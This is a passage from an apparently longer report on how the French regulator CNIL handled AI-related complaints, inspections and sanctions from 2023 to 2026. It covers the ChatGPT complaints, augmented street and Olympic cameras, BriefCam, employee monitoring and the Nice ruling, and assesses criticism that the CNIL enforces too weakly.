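A shortage of staff may be a bigger obstacle than the law. Denis told the Assemblée nationale in December 2025 that she worried the CNIL could not fully meet expectations without more resources, and she wrote in the annual report for 2025 that the AI department would need more people. Of the six posts the CNIL gained in 2025, three went to complaints and inspections, two to the general secretariat, one to public information and none to the AI department. With no new posts in 2026, any additional AI staff would have to come from other departments.

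## Complaints, inspections and sanctions involving AI, 2023 to 2026

### The complaints about ChatGPT

The CNIL received its first complaints about ChatGPT in spring 2023, shortly after Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked the service. The CNIL had confirmed two of them by 5 April, according to The Jakarta Post's *ChatGPT faces growing scrutiny in Europe* (2023). Zoé Vilain of the campaign group Janus International filed the first, complaining that OpenAI had not asked her to agree to any terms of use or privacy policy when she tried to open an account.

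The second complaint came from David Libeau, a developer who had found personal information about himself in ChatGPT's answers. In *ChatGPT will probably never comply with GDPR*, Libeau describes asking ChatGPT who had created a font inspired by the Watch Dogs video game logo. It correctly named him, but when he asked what else this person had done, it produced a completely false biography. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to correct mistakes. Libeau did not want to shut ChatGPT down, but he doubted that such an opaque system could respect the rights of access, correction and erasure.

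By 13 April 2023 the CNIL had received five complaints about ChatGPT, including one from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament, and had opened a procedure to investigate them, as Blocman reported in *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (2023). On 12 April the Italian authority had given OpenAI until 30 April to meet a list of demands, including an age check and a way for people to request corrections. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French digital minister, said that blocking ChatGPT was not the answer. The European Data Protection Board set up a task force so that national authorities could share information about their cases.

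As with Clearview, the one-stop shop did not apply because OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so the CNIL could handle the complaints itself. Vallet (2023), of the CNIL, confirmed this in slides for a talk that June and noted that a procedure was under way.

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI set up an Irish company, and the Irish authority became its lead regulator for cross-border cases. This did not automatically end the national investigations. According to *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, several authorities still had cases open from before that date.

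A new French complaint would probably go to Dublin, as an Austrian one did. The privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority in 2024 that ChatGPT gave inaccurate personal data and that people could not access the data it held on them. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, shows that the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that the case was not its alone to handle. The complaint reached a case-handling unit in Ireland in January 2025 and was still pending 19 months after noyb filed it. A new EU regulation will change the procedure for cross-border complaints from April 2027.

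The CNIL does not mention the five French complaints in the AI section of its annual report for 2023, or in the AI and enforcement chapters of the next two reports. The procedure may still be open, or the CNIL may have closed it or passed it to Ireland without announcing it. Three years would not be unusual for a large case. For example, noyb complained about Google in August 2022, and in September 2025 the CNIL fined the company over advertisements in Gmail.

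The CNIL's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 describe no sanctions over generative AI. Google develops generative AI models, but its fine was over advertisements and cookies. The CNIL may have sanctioned a developer over generative AI without making the sanction public. Its report on 2026 sanctions is not due until 2027.

### Cameras in 2023

The CNIL published its position on augmented cameras in July 2022, and in 2023 it inspected seven communes that used image-analysis software. The software could detect a vehicle going the wrong way, a person in a prohibited area or someone dumping rubbish.

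Some of the programs also read number plates. The inspectors found that local authorities sometimes used plate readers to pursue traffic offences or answer police requests, which is illegal because only the national police may use them for this. The CNIL issued 39 formal notices to communes over the practice, nearly a quarter of all those it issued that year. It reports on plate readers and augmented cameras together, but the 39 notices are weak evidence of enforcement on AI because reading a plate is much simpler than interpreting what people are doing.

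The CNIL also inspected six supermarkets to check on software that detects theft. Three of them had installed an AI system from the same supplier, which the CNIL also inspected. Its only finding at that stage was that the information for customers varied from store to store. The CNIL reports no outcome in the enforcement chapters of its next two annual reports.

The CNIL promised in its AI action plan to inspect the use of AI to fight benefit fraud. Its review of the priority inspections for 2023 covers cameras, mobile apps, a national file of credit defaults and hospital records, but not benefit fraud.

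### The Olympic trial

Parliament had authorised some uses of augmented cameras as an experiment linked to the Paris Olympics, giving them the specific legal basis the CNIL had asked for. The CNIL gave its opinion on the bill in late 2022 and made the Games an inspection priority for 2024.

The CNIL carried out 22 inspections between April and October 2024:

- ten on the data of spectators and participants, for instance in the official ticketing system;
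- six on augmented cameras;
- four on the QR-code passes for restricted zones;
- two on the recruitment of volunteers, for which 300,000 people had applied.

The CNIL found that the organisations generally complied with the rules and that the cameras did only what the law allowed. This finding is useful because an operator could easily have extended the software to other purposes once it was running. But the CNIL doesn't report how often the software missed incidents or raised false alarms, so its findings are not evidence that the cameras made the Games safer.

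### BriefCam and the six communes

The CNIL inspected the Interior Ministry and several communes to see how they used BriefCam, a program that analyses video automatically, and similar software.

The ministry's use came under rules for software that helps investigators connect evidence from different sources. To rely on these rules, the ministry had to send the CNIL a commitment to comply and an assessment of the risks to people's data. The CNIL had never received some of these documents. The inspectors also found an isolated use of facial recognition. The CNIL gave the ministry formal notice on 15 November 2024.

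Six communes also received formal notices for installing software that analysed the behaviour of people in the street in real time, which no law allowed communes to do. It is unclear whether these six were among the seven that the CNIL inspected in 2023.

The communes were in a weaker position than the ministry, which could fix part of its problem by sending the missing documents, because better paperwork could not make real-time behaviour analysis legal. In its annual report for 2025, the CNIL does not say whether the ministry and the communes complied.

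### The employee-monitoring fine

On 19 December 2024, the CNIL fined a property company 40,000 euros for excessive monitoring of its employees. The company's software recorded when an employee had not pressed a key or moved the mouse for a set time of 3 to 15 minutes. It added up these periods of "inactivity", and the company could deduct them from employees' pay if they could not justify them or make up the time. The software also took regular screenshots, and cameras filmed the staff continuously.

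The CNIL considered the system disproportionate because someone who isn't touching the computer may well be working, for example in a meeting or on the phone. It also objected that the screenshots could capture private information.

This was automated monitoring, but probably not AI in the usual sense. The program compared a timer with a limit the employer chose. The CNIL just calls it software, and nothing in its description suggests that the program learned from data or assessed how well someone was working.

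The reasoning would still apply to AI. A system that estimated productivity from typing patterns would also miss work done by phone, and employees might find its conclusions harder to contest than those of a simple timer. This case is the closest the CNIL comes to describing a fine over an AI system in its annual reports for 2024 and 2025. It was one of the two sanctions the CNIL highlighted for 2024, along with the Orange fine.

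### Nice's cameras at school gates

The city of Nice wanted to use software on its surveillance cameras outside schools to detect illegally parked vehicles. On 15 May 2025, the CNIL concluded that the system was unlawful. The Conseil d'État rejected the city's appeal on 30 January 2026.

The court held that the Internal Security Code allows a city to film public roads but does not allow systematic, automated analysis of the images, even to detect something an operator could already see on the screen, such as a car blocking a school entrance. It therefore found that the CNIL had made no error of law.

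The ruling gives much more weight to the position the CNIL took in 2022. Before the ruling, a commune could treat that position as one regulator's reading of a code that was silent on the subject. Nice's system looked for parked cars rather than suspicious people. If the code does not allow even this, communes can hardly use it to justify analysing pedestrians' behaviour. Parliament could still authorise such uses, as it did for the Olympics.

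The case was about whether the CNIL's opinion was right. Nice lost, which leaves it without a legal basis for the software, but it was not fined.

### Tobacconists and self-checkouts

The ruling concerned public roads. Shops come under other rules, and the CNIL has assessed whether each use of their cameras is necessary and proportionate.

Some tobacconists had begun to use cameras that estimate a customer's age, to avoid selling tobacco, alcohol or gambling products to minors. In 2025 the CNIL decided that these cameras were neither necessary nor proportionate, because tobacconists must still ask customers for proof that they are adults. The argument is persuasive, since an estimate cannot prove that a customer who looks 19 is not 17, and the camera analyses every customer's face, including those of people who are clearly adults or are not buying restricted products.

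The CNIL was less restrictive about augmented cameras above self-checkouts, which several store chains had installed. In May 2025 it published a reminder of the rules for using them but did not reject them outright. A supermarket can offer a real choice more easily than a city can, because customers who don't want the software to analyse them can use a staffed checkout. That only works if the store tells customers about the cameras and keeps enough staffed checkouts open.

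In both cases the CNIL explained the law but announced no sanctions. It does not say how many tobacconists had such cameras, or whether they have removed them.

### The warning over remote exams

Also in 2025, the CNIL's president issued a warning to a university that planned to record video and sound while candidates took exams remotely. Students' complaints probably led to the warning, although the CNIL does not say who complained. The president told the university to rethink the project before starting, and in particular to assess the risks and inform students precisely.

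The CNIL mentions no AI in this case. A recording that an invigilator watches is ordinary surveillance, even in a student's bedroom. The case would involve AI if software used facial recognition to check candidates' identity or flagged those who looked away from the screen. The CNIL had advised against both in a September 2023 recommendation, in which it also asked universities to offer an in-person exam where possible.

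A warning is useful before any student has to sit the exam. The CNIL did not name the university, so other universities can learn from the general advice but cannot see exactly what was wrong with the project.

### What the CNIL chose to inspect

The CNIL's inspection priorities explain part of this record, since only some of them have involved AI.

| Year | Inspection priorities | Reported inspections of AI |
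|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Augmented cameras, tracking by mobile apps, credit defaults, hospital records | Seven communes, six supermarkets and a software supplier |
| 2024 | Olympics, minors' data, loyalty schemes and digital receipts, right of access | Six inspections of Olympic cameras |
| 2025 | Mobile apps, cybersecurity of local authorities, prison records, right to erasure | None under these priorities |

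The table leaves out inspections that followed complaints or news stories, such as those on BriefCam. The six Olympic camera inspections were less than 2% of the 321 the CNIL carried out in 2024. None of the four priorities for 2025 was specifically about AI, although the CNIL had just put AI first in its strategic plan for 2025 to 2028.

Cookies, the filming of employees and data security were among the main themes of the CNIL's sanctions in 2025. In the filming cases, the CNIL objected to cameras recording people at work all day, not to software analysing the images. Victor Nicolle, its head of inspections and sanctions, said that cybersecurity accounted for a third of inspections and nearly 30% of sanctions. Most of the cybersecurity cases involved familiar failings such as weak passwords and shared accounts.

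In the edition for 2025, Denis announced cybersecurity inspections throughout 2026 to check whether organisations with large databases had added a second login step for remote access. She also planned further work on minors' data. She said the CNIL would inspect and punish bad practice under its new AI Act role, but did not announce a specific campaign on AI developers.

### The dispute over weak enforcement

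The criticism that the CNIL is too accommodating goes back at least to the 2022 consultation, when Renaissance Numérique made it about augmented cameras. There is now more evidence for it. The CNIL has clearly opposed most street cameras with analysis software, but its known measures against communes are formal notices and an opinion. Three years after the ChatGPT complaints, it had still not told the public what became of them.

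The CNIL argues in its defence that support should come before punishment. In the annual report for 2023, Denis wrote that support prepares for the future, whereas a sanction reprimands past conduct. She acknowledged that support also depends on the deterrent effect of sanctions, but said she would continue to favour compliance over punishment.

In the edition for 2024, she said the CNIL's method for cookies, clarifying the rules first and inspecting afterwards, was effective. Some evidence supports this. Five years after the CNIL published its cookie guidance, Nicolle said that inspectors still found breaches, but fewer elementary ones, such as a site with no cookie banner. The CNIL also backed the guidance with very large fines, including those against Google and Shein.

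The CNIL used the same method for mobile apps. It began work in 2022, published its final recommendations in September 2024 and started a campaign of inspections in spring 2025. It checked ten apps or suppliers of code for apps that year. Its guidance on developing AI was largely complete by July 2025. With a similar gap between guidance and inspections, it would have started inspecting AI developers in early 2026.

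The defence is fairly strong for training AI models. Developers had good reason to be unsure how the GDPR applied to a model that might have memorised personal data, and the European authorities only published their joint opinion on this in December 2024. It would have been harsh to fine a company for breaking rules that the regulators were still working out.

The CNIL's enforcement record is weaker on street cameras. It had clarified the rules by July 2022 but did not give the six communes formal notice until more than two years later. A formal notice may well be enough if a commune then switches the software off, but the public needs to know whether that happened.

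The defence hardly applies to Vilain's complaint about ChatGPT. Companies had to tell people how they used their data long before ChatGPT existed. The CNIL could have checked OpenAI's sign-up page for a privacy policy in an afternoon, without settling the difficult technical question of whether a person's data can be removed from a model.
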